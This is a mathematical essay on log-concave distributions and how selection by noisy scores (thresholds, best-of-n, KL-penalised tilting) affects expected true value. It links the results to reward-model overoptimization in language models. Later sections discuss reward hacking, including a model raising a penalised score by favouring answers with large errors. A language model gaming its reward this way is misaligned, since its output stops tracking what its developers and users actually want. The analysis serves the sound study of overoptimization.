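The logistic density, e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x))², looks much like a normal curve but has exponential tails. Its logarithm is −x − 2 log(1 + e^(−x)). Differentiating once gives −1 + 2/(1 + e^x), and differentiating again gives

(log f)″(x) = −2e^x/(1 + e^x)² = −2f(x)

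This is negative too, though it approaches zero in the tails, where log f is almost straight.

The densities proportional to exp(−|x|^r) include the normal (r = 2) and the Laplace (r = 1), which consists of two exponential curves back to back. Away from x = 0,

(log f)″(x) = −r(r − 1)|x|^(r−2)

If r > 1, the second derivative of log f is negative. If r = 1, it is zero except at x = 0, where the slope of log f drops from 1 to −1. The density is still log-concave because a concave function's slope can fall suddenly but never rise. If r < 1, the second derivative is positive on both sides of zero, so the density is not log-concave. The family is therefore log-concave exactly when r ≥ 1.

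Student's t distribution has a bell-shaped density whose tails become lighter as its parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, increases. With ν = 1 it is the Cauchy distribution. Here

log f(x) = −((ν + 1)/2) · log(1 + x²/ν) + constant

(log f)′(x) = −(ν + 1)x / (ν + x²)

(log f)″(x) = −(ν + 1)(ν − x²) / (ν + x²)²

The second derivative of the t distribution's log density is negative in the middle but positive once |x| exceeds √ν, so no t distribution is log-concave. For ν = 4, an error of 3 has about 30 percent of the density of an error of 2, but an error of 101 has about 95 percent of the density of an error of 100. The proof requires that this ratio not rise as the errors get larger, but in the tail it rises toward 1.

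The probability in the convex part, more than √ν from zero, shrinks as ν grows. It is half for Cauchy errors (ν = 1), about 12 percent when ν = 4 and about 1.5 percent when ν = 9.

### A table of common distributions

For whole-number variables, the condition p_k² ≥ p_{k−1} · p_{k+1} means that the ratio p_{k+1}/p_k never rises as k rises. The table gives this ratio for the discrete distributions and the second derivative of log f for most of the continuous ones. The formulas are for the standard version of each distribution, except that the normal has standard deviation σ.

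| Distribution | Parameters | Log-concave? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | any | yes | −1/σ² |
| Laplace | any | yes | log f is two straight lines that meet at a peak |
| Logistic | any | yes | −2f(x) |
| Gumbel | any | yes | −e^(−x) |
| Exponential | any | yes | log f is a straight line |
| Uniform on an interval | any | yes | log f is constant |
| Gamma | shape c ≥ 1 | yes | (1 − c)/x² |
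| Weibull | shape c ≥ 1 | yes | (1 − c)(1 + c·x^c)/x² |
| Beta | p ≥ 1 and q ≥ 1 | yes | (1 − p)/x² + (1 − q)/(1 − x)² |
| Binomial (n trials, success chance p) | any | yes | the ratio (n − k)p/((k + 1)(1 − p)) falls |
| Poisson (mean λ) | any | yes | the ratio λ/(k + 1) falls |
| Geometric | any | yes | the ratio is constant |
| Cauchy | any | no | positive when x² > 1 |
| Student's t | any ν | no | positive when x² > ν |
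| Pareto (density βx^(−β−1) for x ≥ 1) | any | no | (β + 1)/x², positive everywhere |
| Lognormal | any | no | (log x)/x², positive when x > 1 |
| Gamma | c < 1 | no | (1 − c)/x², positive everywhere |
| Weibull | c < 1 | no | the formula above, now positive everywhere |
| Beta | p < 1 or q < 1 | no | positive near 0 or near 1 |

The table's classification of every continuous distribution matches that in *Log-concave Probability and its Applications* (Bagnoli and Bergstrom, 2004). A few formulas in that paper's tables contain misprints, but its remarks on the individual distributions give the correct conditions. For example, one table lists the beta distribution as not log-concave when a parameter is above 1, instead of below 1. The discrete classifications agree with *Log-concave Probability Distributions* (An, 1995). An's definition for discrete variables uses only the order of the possible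 values, not the distances between them, so the earlier example of an error that is either 0 or 6 also counts as log-concave under that definition.

The conditions on the gamma, Weibull and beta distributions come from a factor such as x^(c−1) in each density. The logarithm of this factor is (c − 1) log x, which is concave if c is at least 1. If c is less than 1, the logarithm is convex and the density goes to infinity at zero. For example, the square of a standard normal variable has a gamma distribution with shape 1/2, so its density is not log-concave. The sum of two or more independent squares has a gamma distribution with shape at least 1, so its density is log-concave.

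### Operations that preserve log-concavity

Real errors seldom follow a single textbook distribution. A plot's error might combine the effects of soil, weather and weighing, and the company might discard some readings or average others. Several such operations preserve log-concavity.

Shifting and scaling are the simplest operations that preserve log-concavity. Adding a constant to the error moves the graph of log f sideways, and multiplying the error by a nonzero constant stretches, squeezes or reflects the graph. A concave function stays concave under all these changes. A log-concave error therefore remains log-concave if the weighing scale reads two kilograms too high on every plot.

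Truncating a distribution to an interval means discarding all values outside the interval and rescaling the density inside it. Rescaling only adds a constant to log f, so a log-concave density stays log-concave. Truncation can also make a density log-concave when it wasn't before. Bagnoli and Bergstrom note that a t distribution with ν degrees of freedom becomes log-concave when truncated to [−√ν, √ν] or any interval within it.

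The product of two log-concave densities, rescaled to have area 1, is also log-concave, because the logarithms add and a sum of concave functions is concave. Among items with score s, the density of the true value is proportional to f_V(v) f_X(s − v). So if the true value and the error both have log-concave densities, the true value also has a log-concave density among items with the same score.

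Order statistics preserve log-concavity, as An shows using products. Suppose the company grows each variety on five plots, with independent log-concave errors from the same distribution, and uses the median harvest as the score. If a single error has density f and is at most x with probability F(x), the density of the median error is proportional to F(x)² (1 − F(x))² f(x). Each factor is log-concave, so the density of the median error is too.

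A joint density of several variables is log-concave if it satisfies the same inequality as before, with points in space in place of numbers. Integrating out some of the variables leaves a log-concave marginal density for the rest, a harder result that András Prékopa proved in the early 1970s. His result gives another proof that a sum of independent log-concave variables is log-concave, because f_V(v) f_X(s − v) is log-concave in v and s together, and integrating out v leaves the density of the score. The sum is also log-concave when the variables are dependent, provided their joint density is log-concave, as with an error made up of two correlated normal parts.

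*Inference and Modeling with Log-concave Distributions* (2010) points out that sums and marginals of single-peaked distributions need not have a single peak. Ibragimov proved in 1956 that a variable has a log-concave density exactly when its sum with every independent single-peaked variable is also single-peaked.

If a sequence of log-concave distributions converges to some distribution, the limit is also log-concave. But distributions that are not log-concave can have a log-concave limit. For example, Student's t converges to the normal distribution as ν grows, although no t distribution is log-concave.

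### Mixtures

A mixture of log-concave distributions need not be log-concave. In a mixture, some plots receive an error from one distribution and the rest from another, whereas in a sum every plot receives both errors.

Take an equal mixture of two normal distributions with means −a and a and the same standard deviation σ. Its density is proportional to

exp(−(x − a)²/(2σ²)) + exp(−(x + a)²/(2σ²))

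Expanding the squares and taking out the common factor turns this into

2 · exp(−(x² + a²)/(2σ²)) · cosh(ax/σ²)

where cosh(y) is (e^y + e^(−y))/2. The second derivative of log cosh(y) is 1/cosh²(y), so

(log f)″(x) = −1/σ² + (a²/σ⁴) / cosh²(ax/σ²)

Since cosh has its minimum value of 1 at zero, the right-hand side is largest at x = 0, where it equals (a² − σ²)/σ⁴. The mixture is therefore log-concave exactly when a ≤ σ, that is, when the two means are at most two standard deviations apart.

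This criterion does not depend on the weights. Giving the components weights w and 1 − w only changes cosh(ax/σ²) to cosh(ax/σ² + δ), with δ = ½ log(w/(1 − w)). This moves the point where the second derivative is largest but does not change its largest value. Dunn, Gangrade and colleagues (2021), in *Universal inference meets random projections*, state the criterion for unit variance in any number of dimensions and use such mixtures to try out a statistical test for log-concavity.

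A rare fault can damage log-concavity as much as a common one. Suppose the ordinary error is normal with standard deviation 1, and on one plot in a hundred a jammed spreader adds 3 to the harvest. The density of the combined error has only one peak, because the second component is too small to make a bump. But the means are 3 standard deviations apart, so the density is not log-concave. The second derivative of its logarithm reaches 1.25 at an error of about 3.03, where the two components contribute equally.

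A mixture can also fail to be log-concave when its components have the same mean. Suppose 90 percent of the errors are normal with standard deviation 1 and the rest are normal with standard deviation 5, all with mean zero. At an error of 3, the second derivative of log f is about 1.5, which is positive, so f is not log-concave. Small errors come mostly from the narrow component and large ones from the wide component, so log f falls steeply at first and then flattens out.

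A mixture of exponential error distributions with different means is never log-concave. An shows that a mixture of log-convex densities, those whose logarithm is convex, is also log-convex. The logarithm of an exponential density is a straight line, which is both concave and convex, so any mixture of exponentials is log-convex. If their means differ, the logarithm of the mixture is no longer straight, so it cannot also be concave. Some of the failing distributions in the table are mixtures of log-concave ones. Student's t, for instance, is a mixture of normal distributions with different variances.

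Mixtures of other shapes do not have such a simple criterion. In *Mixture and separation of log-concave measures*, Boedihardjo and Xie (2026) study mixtures of two distributions in two or more dimensions. If the two means and covariances are close enough relative to the combined spread, some distributions with those means and covariances have log-concave mixtures for all weights. If they are too far apart, no mixture with the given weights is log-concave, whatever the shapes of the components. That limit grows as one component becomes rarer. A one-dimensional example shows why the weights can matter outside the normal case. If we split an exponential distribution with mean 1 at the value 5, the upper part has a mean of 6 and a weight of only 0.7 percent, but mixing the two parts in these proportions gives back the exponential distribution, which is log-concave.

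### Tails and hazard rates

The tails of a log-concave density are no heavier than those of some exponential, so all its moments are finite, as An notes.

Some distributions can be ruled out without differentiating, because a log-concave density has finite moments of every order and tails that decay at least exponentially. The Cauchy distribution has no mean, and a t distribution with ν degrees of freedom has no finite moment of order ν or above, so neither is log-concave. The lognormal distribution has all its moments, but it isn't log-concave either, because its right tail decays more slowly than any exponential.

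A log-concave density also has a rising hazard rate, or at least one that never falls. The hazard rate at x compares the density of errors at x with the probability of an error above x:

h(x) = f(x) / P(X > x)

The name comes from the study of lifetimes, where h(x) is the rate at which machines of age x break down. To see why it never falls, turn the fraction upside down:

1/h(x) = ∫₀^∞ f(x + u)/f(x) du

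For each u, log-concavity means that f(x + u)/f(x) never rises as x rises. The integral therefore never rises, so h(x) never falls.

Bagnoli and Bergstrom show that if X has a log-concave density, its average excess over a level x, E[X − x | X > x], never rises with x. For a standard normal error, the average excess is about 0.53 at x = 1 and 0.28 at x = 3. For an exponential error with mean 1, it is always 1. For a Pareto error with β = 3, which is not log-concave, it is x/2, so errors above 10 exceed 10 by an average of 5.

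A hazard rate that never falls is enough by itself to make the right tail light. P(X > x) equals exp(−R(x)), where R(x) is the hazard accumulated up to x. If the hazard rate never falls, R(x) eventually grows at least in proportion to x, so P(X > x) falls at least exponentially fast. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) quotes a theorem by Foss and colleagues that the right tail is heavy if and only if the lower limit of R(x)/x, as x grows, is zero.

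A distribution can have a rising hazard rate or a light tail without being log-concave. Bagnoli and Bergstrom give the example of a Pareto distribution reflected about zero. Its density increases up to −1, where its support ends, so its hazard rate rises, but the density is log-convex and has a heavy left tail. The normal mixtures above and the gamma distribution with shape below 1 have light tails but are not log-concave.

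Lehtomaa (2015), in *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, gives a pair of densities on the positive numbers that separates the two ideas neatly. One is proportional to exp(−x − √x) and the other to exp(−x + √x). The second derivatives of their logarithms are

¼ x^(−3/2) and −¼ x^(−3/2)

Both distributions have light tails, but exp(−x − √x), which has the lighter tail, is not log-concave, while the other is.

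The difference affects how a large score divides between the true value and the error. Let V and X be independent with the same density from this pair. By symmetry, m(s) is s/2 in either case. Lehtomaa shows that for exp(−x + √x), V and X each make up about half of a very large score. For exp(−x − √x), either V or X makes up nearly all of it, with equal probability. Statisticians usually associate this behaviour with heavy tails.

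*Testing Tail Weight of a Distribution Via Hazard Rate* (2020) defines a heavy tail by a falling hazard rate, so a density proportional to exp(−x − √x) counts as heavy-tailed under that definition. The same density is light-tailed under the definition that compares the tail with exponentials.

### Log-concave distribution functions

In economics, "log-concave" often describes the distribution function F(x) = P(X ≤ x) instead of the density. This condition is weaker, because a log-concave density makes both F(x) and 1 − F(x) log-concave, but F can be log-concave when the density is not.

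The Pareto and lognormal distributions both have log-concave distribution functions. The Pareto density falls throughout its range, so its distribution function is concave there, and the logarithm of a positive concave function is concave. The lognormal distribution function is N(log x), where N is the standard normal distribution function. Since log N is concave and increasing, and log x is concave, log N(log x) is concave too.

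Bagnoli and Bergstrom list work on contracts, regulation and auctions that assumes log-concave distribution functions. That assumption is not enough for Efron's theorem, because the proof uses a ratio of densities. Pareto errors, for example, have a log-concave distribution function, but the ratio f_X(s₂ − v)/f_X(s₁ − v) falls as v rises, over all true values v that could produce both scores.

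## Why does log-concave error rule out collapse under selection?

The function m(s) gives the expected true value of varieties that score exactly s, but a seed company usually keeps every variety above some level, or only the top performer. The expected true value of what it keeps is an average of m over a range of scores, and harder selection gives higher scores more weight in that average. So if m never falls as the score rises, harder selection never lowers the average.

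### Raising a threshold

Threshold selection means keeping only the items whose score is at least t. Their expected true value is the average of m over their scores:

E[V | U ≥ t] = E[m(U) | U ≥ t]

Suppose the company raises the threshold from t₁ to t₂. The varieties it newly rejects scored below t₂, so their expected true value is at most m(t₂). The varieties it still keeps scored t₂ or more, so theirs is at least m(t₂). Removing the rejected group therefore cannot lower the average. (V needs a finite mean, or the average might not exist.) If V is also log-concave, the same result follows from letting the top of the band go to infinity in Efron's corollary about banded scores, which Saumard and Wellner also list.

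In the running example with normal V and X, the top 10 percent of varieties have an expected true value of 0.78, the top 1 percent 1.19, and the top 0.1 percent 1.51.

The argument also works with the probability P(V > v | U = s) in place of m(s). A stricter threshold therefore never lowers the chance that a kept variety has a true value above v, for any v.

### Keeping the best of n

Best-of-n means drawing n items independently and keeping the one with the highest score. The company might plant n varieties and sell only the one that scores highest. The AI company OpenAI describes the same procedure for language models, where one model produces n answers, a second model scores them, and only the highest-scoring answer is used.

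Once the company knows all n scores, the losers' scores give no further information about the winner's true value, because the items are independent. The winner's expected true value is therefore m at the highest score. Averaging over the possible highest scores gives

E[V of the winner] = E[m(max(U₁, …, U_n))]

Adding one more variety to the trial can raise the highest score but never lower it, and the same is true of m at the highest score. Since this holds for every possible set of scores, it also holds on average, so the winner's expected true value never falls as n grows. A particular trial can still turn out worse, because the extra variety may win by luck and displace a better one.

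Calculating the winner's expected true value requires the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. This has no exact formula for general n, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 1.539 for n = 10 and 2.508 for n = 100. For n = 1,000, SAS's *The asymptotic expected value of the range for normal data* gives an expected distance of 6.483 between the highest and lowest draws. By symmetry, the expected maximum is half that, 3.241. The scores in the running example have variance 5, so the expected highest score is √5 times the expected maximum for standard normal draws, and the winner's expected true value is one fifth of its expected score.

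| n | Expected score of the winner | Expected true value | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

The winner's score overstates its true value by more as n grows. In auctions this is called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's worth. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, connect the winner's curse with a worse outcome, in which selecting beyond a "hacking threshold" keeps raising the score but lowers the expected true value. They call this pattern inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n, although they also list steady improvement as a possible case.

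With independent log-concave error, best-of-n has no hacking threshold, meaning no n beyond which the expected true value of the selected item falls. The highest-scoring of 1,000 varieties is overrated by 5.80 points on average, but its expected true value is still higher than that of the highest-scoring of 100.

So if the winner's expected true value falls as n grows, the error cannot be both independent and log-concave. For instance, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) attribute the falls they measured in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* mainly to "extremal Goodhart", in which selection leads to items unlike those used to train the scoring model.

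### Why the gain cannot vanish

If m never falls, it could still be constant, which would make selection useless. This is a concern because m was constant at every score above 1 in the earlier example with exponential error.

Suppose that V has finite variance. A log-concave error always does. Since V and X are independent, the covariance of V with the score V + X is just the variance of V. Replacing V by its expected value at each score leaves that covariance unchanged, so

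Cov(m(U), U) = Cov(V, U) = Var(V)

A constant has zero covariance with every variable, so m can be constant only if V is constant, in which case there are no differences in V to select for.

The average of m over all items is E[V]. Since m is not constant, it exceeds E[V] at some scores, and since it never falls, it exceeds E[V] at all higher scores as well. Let s₀ be one such score. Then for every threshold t ≥ s₀,

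E[V | U ≥ t] ≥ m(s₀) > E[V]

The gap between m(s₀) and E[V] does not depend on t. The limit as t rises therefore lies strictly above E[V], which rules out collapse.

(The finite variance is a convenience. For each fixed error, arctan U rises strictly with V, so Cov(V, arctan U) is positive unless V is constant. A constant m would make this covariance zero too, and because arctan is bounded, the argument needs only a finite mean.)

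Best-of-n has the same limit as threshold selection. As n grows, the highest score eventually passes any level that scores can exceed, so the winner's expected true value approaches the limit of m at the top of the score range. This limit is infinite in the normal example but only 0.58 in the example with exponential error, compared with an average of 0.5 without selection.

The gain from best-of-n begins with the second item. Because m never falls, its value at the higher of two scores is the larger of m(U₁) and m(U₂), which exceeds their average by half the distance between them. Therefore

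E[V of the better scorer of two] − E[V] = ½ · E|m(U₁) − m(U₂)|

and this is positive unless m is constant. In the normal example it is about 0.25.

### What independence guarantees by itself

The covariance step works for any independent error, log-concave or not, so m exceeds E[V] at some scores. Without log-concavity, though, these may not be the highest scores.

Even so, threshold selection with independent error can never do worse on average than picking at random. Thomas and Kwa set this as an exercise in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* and give a short proof. Fix the error at some value x. An item then passes the threshold exactly when V ≥ t − x, and removing the lowest true values cannot lower the average:

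E[V | U ≥ t, X = x] = E[V | V ≥ t − x] ≥ E[V]

The equality relies on independence, since otherwise items with error x might have unusual true values even before selection. Averaging over the errors of the items that pass gives E[V | U ≥ t] ≥ E[V].

The same bound holds for best-of-n, assuming no ties. Given the runner-up's score t, the winner has the same distribution as a random item that scores above t. So best-of-n is threshold selection with the runner-up's score as the threshold, and the winner's expected true value is an average of E[V | U ≥ t] over the possible values of t.

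Even when the error is independent of the true value, selecting harder can lose some of the gain from selection. Take the earlier example in which V is 0 or 1 with equal chance and the error is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. With no selection, the expected true value is 0.5. Keeping only scores of at least 1 raises it to 0.65, but raising the threshold to 2 lowers it to 0.55. With some heavy-tailed errors, the whole gain disappears as the threshold rises without limit. Independence guarantees only that selecting scores above a threshold never brings the expected true value below E[V]. If the error is also log-concave, raising the threshold never lowers the expected true value.

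### A weaker condition for thresholds

A company that uses thresholds needs only the average above the threshold to rise, even if m doesn't rise at every score. A condition on the tail probability P(X > x) is enough to make that average rise.

Among the items that pass the threshold t, V has the density

p(v | U ≥ t) = f_V(v) · P(X ≥ t − v) / P(U ≥ t)

which Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use as the starting point for their own analysis of thresholds. It has the same form as the density at a single score, with the tail probability of the error in place of its density. For two thresholds t₁ < t₂, dividing one density by the other gives a constant times

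P(X ≥ t₂ − v) / P(X ≥ t₁ − v)

This fraction is the probability that an item with true value v passes the higher threshold, given that it has passed the lower one. If the fraction never falls as v rises, the ratio of the two densities crosses 1 only once, and stochastic dominance follows as before. The argument with four errors applies here too, and shows that the fraction never falls, for any pair of thresholds, exactly when P(X > x) is a log-concave function of x.

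For an error with a density, this condition holds exactly when the hazard rate never falls. The reflected Pareto distribution therefore meets it, as does every log-concave density.

Raising the threshold can raise the expected true value of the kept items even when a higher exact score means a lower expected true value. Changing the error probabilities in the small example to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 makes the expected true value m(s) fall from 0.5 at a score of 1 to 0.25 at a score of 2. But the probabilities that the error is at least 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and 0.8² is more than 1 × 0.6, so the tail probability is log-concave. As the threshold goes from 0 to 3, the expected true value of the kept items rises from 0.50 to 0.56, 0.57 and 1. The company should choose a variety that scored 1 over one that scored 2, but it should still prefer a threshold of 2 to a threshold of 1, because varieties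 that scored 1 have a lower expected true value than those that scored 2 or 3 taken together.

For continuous scores, differentiating the average gives the general rule:

d/dt E[V | U ≥ t] = h_U(t) · (E[V | U ≥ t] − m(t))

where h_U is the hazard rate of the score. Raising the threshold helps whenever the items right at the threshold are worse than the average of the items above it.

The condition on the tail is also enough for best-of-n, because an extra item never lowers the runner-up's score, which is the threshold the winner has to beat. Collapse is impossible too. E[V | U ≥ t] must exceed E[V] at some t, since otherwise m would be constant, and E[V | U ≥ t] never falls as t increases further.

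No weaker condition on the error would work for every V. If P(X > x) is not log-concave, there are two true values v < w and two thresholds for which the fraction of cases passing the looser threshold that also pass the stricter one is smaller at w than at v. If V takes these two values with equal probability, the stricter threshold gives the lower expected true value.

### Maximising the score with a KL penalty

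Developers of language models often optimise a score through training instead of picking among finished answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to write answers that a reward model, trained to predict human preferences, scores highly. To keep the new model close to the one they started from, developers subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, under the new distribution, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Write a for the base distribution over answers, q for the new one and β for the strength of the penalty. The quantity to maximise is

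E_q[U] − β · KL(q ‖ a)

The best q is an exponential tilting of the base distribution, which multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(U/β) and rescales:

q*(y) = a(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(U/β) under the base distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give this optimum for language models, and Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives it without any calculus. Writing out KL(q ‖ q*) and rearranging leads to

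E_q[U] − β · KL(q ‖ a) = β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ q*)

On the right, only the last term depends on q, and it is best to make it zero by choosing q = q*.

Now let the score be V + X with independent V and X. The factor exp(U/β) splits into exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so after tilting, the joint density of the true value and the error is proportional to

f_V(v) e^(v/β) · f_X(x) e^(x/β)

V and X are still independent, and integrating over x removes the error's factor altogether. Tilting by the noisy score therefore changes the distribution of V exactly as tilting by V itself would, with the same β. With λ = 1/β, the expected true value at the optimum is

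E_λ[V] = E[V e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)]

and the quotient rule gives its rate of change:

d/dλ E_λ[V] = E_λ[V²] − (E_λ[V])² = Var_λ(V)

As developers weaken the penalty, the expected true value V rises at a rate equal to the variance of V under the current tilted distribution. This rate also equals the covariance of V with the score under that distribution, and the no-collapse proof uses the same identity.

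Tilting raises the expected true value whether or not the error is log-concave. With the error probabilities of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, for which a higher threshold lowered the expected true value, tilting raises it steadily, from 0.5 at λ = 0 to 0.73 at λ = 1 and 0.88 at λ = 2. When two items have the same error, tilting favours the better one by a factor that doesn't depend on the error. A threshold favours the better item only if the error lets that item pass but not the worse one.

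In the normal example, tilting gives an expected true value of λ and an expected score of 5λ, at a KL divergence of 2.5λ². For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly with n. OpenAI notes that a divergence of 10 takes about 60,000 draws. The best of 100 has a divergence of 3.62 and an expected true value of 1.12, compared with 1.20 for tilting at the same divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) fitted the same kind of curve to both methods in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* and report that they also behave similarly in practice.

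Unlike threshold selection, tilting requires Z to be finite for the optimum to exist, so both E[e^(V/β)] and E[e^(X/β)] must be finite. A heavy right tail in V violates this condition, but it is not a problem under threshold selection as long as V has a mean.

Z can also be infinite when the error is log-concave. For an exponential error with mean 1, E[e^(X/β)] is infinite when β is 1 or less. The penalised score then has no maximum, and a model can raise it without limit by favouring answers with large errors while the expected true value stays at E[V]. Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed error this is possible for every β. They also state that if V and X are light-tailed and V is unbounded, the expected true value at the optimum grows without limit as β goes to zero. But this assumes that an optimum exists for every β, and with the exponential error none exists when β is 1 or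 less.

Computing an exact tilt is impractical for a language model because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Khalaf and colleagues study a substitute called soft best-of-n, which draws n items and picks item i with probability proportional to exp(λU_i). With the n scores held fixed, the derivative of the pick's expected true value with respect to λ is the covariance of m(U_i) and U_i under these probabilities. If the error is log-concave, m never falls as the score rises, so the covariance is never negative, and the expected true value never falls as λ goes from zero, where the pick is random, to infinity, where it is the top scorer. Log-concavity matters again here because the choice is among a few candidates with known scores.

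Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which comes very close to the exact tilt when scores are uniformly distributed. It keeps the top scorer from a random number of draws, equal to one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ. Increasing μ shifts the number of draws upwards, so with log-concave error it never lowers the winner's expected true value.

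## How much true value does a higher score bring?

Efron's theorem gives the direction in which the expected true value moves, but not how far. It allows m(s) to rise in proportion to the score, as in the fully normal example, or to stay constant, as it did at scores above 1 in the example with exponential error. The seed company needs the slope m′(s) to know how much one more point of score adds to the expected true value, and the limit of m(s) as s grows to know how high very strict selection can push it.

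### How a point of score divides

When V and X both have log-concave densities, each extra point of score divides between the expected true value and the expected error, and neither share is negative. In terms of the slope,

0 ≤ m′(s) ≤ 1

The upper bound needs a log-concave V. With the two families of wheat, the slope was 9/4 at a score of 0.

Saumard and Wellner's 2017 paper divides the point more finely. Take a true value v and the error x = s − v that goes with it. Then

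p(v | s) = ∂/∂s P(V > v | U = s) + ∂/∂s P(X > x | U = s)

where v and x stay fixed during the differentiation. With log-concave V and X, neither term is negative. Dividing the first term by p(v | s) gives a number between 0 and 1. It is the speed at which the quantile of V located at v moves up as the score rises, and m′(s) is the average of these speeds over all items with score s.

Suppose, for example, that V and X are exponential with the same mean. Then the true value among items with score s is uniform between 0 and s. Its quantile at fraction u is u × s, which rises by u points for each point of score. The lowest quantiles hardly rise, the highest rise by almost a full point, and the average rise is half a point.

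### Normal error and Tweedie's formula

For normal error with mean 0 and variance τ², φ_X′(x) is x/τ², and the covariance formula for the slope becomes

m′(s) = Var(V | U = s) / τ²

for any distribution of V. *A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise* (2021) credits this identity to Hatsell and Nolte and uses it to argue that m has an inverse. The variance of V at a given score is positive unless V is constant, so m(s) rises strictly and normal error never produces a flat stretch.

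There is also a formula for m(s) itself, which follows from the earlier identity φ_U′(s) = E[φ_X′(X) | U = s]. With normal error, the right-hand side is the expected error divided by τ², or (s − m(s))/τ². Since φ_U = −log f_U, rearranging gives

m(s) = s + τ² (log f_U)′(s)

This is Tweedie's formula. Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) traces it to a 1956 paper by Herbert Robbins and studies it as a remedy for the winner's curse, which it calls selection bias. *Tweedie's Formula and Score-Driven Updating* (2026) proves that the formula holds for every distribution of V.

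Tweedie's formula does not include the density of the true value, so a company that knows τ² can work out m(s) from the distribution of the scores alone. Suppose it knows that its errors are normal with variance 4 and finds that 7.4 times as many varieties score close to 4 as close to 6. The logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, so log f_U falls by about 2 between 4 and 6, a slope of about −1. The expected true value at a score of 5 is then about 5 − 4 × 1 = 1, as in the running example.

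*Tweedie Calculus* (2026) describes the correction as a move towards regions where scores are more common. It also notes that the best estimates of the density's derivative converge at polynomial rates, meaning their error shrinks like a power of the sample size. This is much faster than the logarithmic rates Xie found for the quantiles of V. But at the highest scores, the company has few varieties from which to estimate the slope of log f_U, and those are the varieties it most wants to judge.

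Geneticists face the same problem when they estimate the effects of many DNA variants and then report the largest. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes a method by Ferguson and colleagues that uses all the standardised estimates together. It sorts them into intervals of equal width to estimate their density, then applies Tweedie's formula to that density. An older approach corrects each estimate separately, so it doesn't use the other variants to judge how common large effects are.

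Differentiating Tweedie's formula gives the slope in terms of the scores:

m′(s) = 1 + τ² (log f_U)″(s)

So with normal error, the slope exceeds 1 exactly where log f_U curves upwards. For the two families of wheat, the scores are an equal mixture of normals with means −3 and 3 and variance 4. The second derivative of log f_U at zero is (9 − 4)/16 = 5/16, so the slope there is 1 + 4 × 5/16, which is again 9/4.

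When the true value and the error are both normal, the slope is the constant Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)). An appendix to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* shows that the same formula holds approximately at any fixed score if V is normal and the error, which need not be normal, always stays within δ of its mean. The discrepancy becomes negligible compared with Var(X) as δ shrinks.

The words "at any fixed score" matter. Suppose that V is standard normal and the error is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. At a score of 100, the formula gives an expected error of 0.33, more than three times the largest possible error. The true m(s) is always within 0.1 of the score.

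### A bound from the curvature of the potentials

For non-normal errors, one can still bound the slope by comparing how sharply the two potentials curve. Since m′(s) = 1 − Cov(V, φ_V′(V) | U = s), an upper bound on the covariance gives a lower bound on the slope.

Menz and Otto's inequality from the earlier proof supplies that upper bound. In the form given in *Weighted Poincaré inequalities, concentration inequalities and tail bounds* (2018), it applies to a density exp(−φ) with φ″ > 0 and two smooth functions g and h:

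|Cov(g, h)| ≤ max |h′/φ″| · E|g′|

It is called the asymmetric Brascamp–Lieb inequality because it uses the largest value of one derivative and the average of the other. The original Brascamp–Lieb inequality bounds a variance: Var(h) ≤ E[(h′)²/φ″]. In *Asymmetric Covariance Estimates of Brascamp-Lieb Type and Related Inequalities for Log-concave Measures* (2011), Carlen, Cordero-Erausquin and Lieb proved a family of inequalities that includes both and holds in any number of dimensions.

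Among items with score s, the potential of V is φ_V(v) + φ_X(s − v) plus a constant, so its second derivative is φ_V″(v) + φ_X″(s − v). Taking g(v) = v and h = φ_V′ bounds the covariance by the largest value of φ_V″/(φ_V″ + φ_X″). Subtracting from 1 gives

m′(s) ≥ min over v of φ_X″(s − v) / (φ_V″(v) + φ_X″(s − v))

The minimum is over all pairs of a true value and an error that add up to s. Swapping V and X gives the matching upper bound, so m′(s) lies between the smallest and largest values of this fraction. The expected true value rises more with each extra point of score when the error's potential curves more sharply relative to the true value's.

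For two normals with variances σ² and τ², the second derivatives are 1/σ² and 1/τ² everywhere, so the fraction is always σ²/(σ² + τ²) and the bound is exact. In the running example, the fraction is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1) = 1/5.

For Laplace error with scale b, the bound adds nothing to the fact that m never falls, because the potential |x|/b has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at the kink, which makes the minimum zero. An error with density proportional to exp(−x⁴) has much lighter tails than a normal error, but the bound usually adds nothing there either, because the second derivative of its potential is zero at x = 0.

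The bound is useful when φ_X″ is at least some c > 0 everywhere and φ_V″ is at most some C. The slope is then at least c/(C + c) at every score. In their survey, Saumard and Wellner call errors that meet the condition on φ_X″ strongly log-concave. The density of such an error is the product of a normal density and a log-concave function. For example, suppose the error is normal with variance 4 and V has the standard logistic distribution, whose potential has a second derivative of at most 1/2. Then c = 1/4 and C = 1/2, so each extra point of score raises the expected true value by at least a third of a point.

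### What happens at very high scores

If a log-concave error has no upper bound, the slope φ_X′(x) of its potential rises with x to a limit λ, which is either a positive number or infinite. Far out in the upper tail, increasing the error by one point multiplies its density by about e^(−λ).

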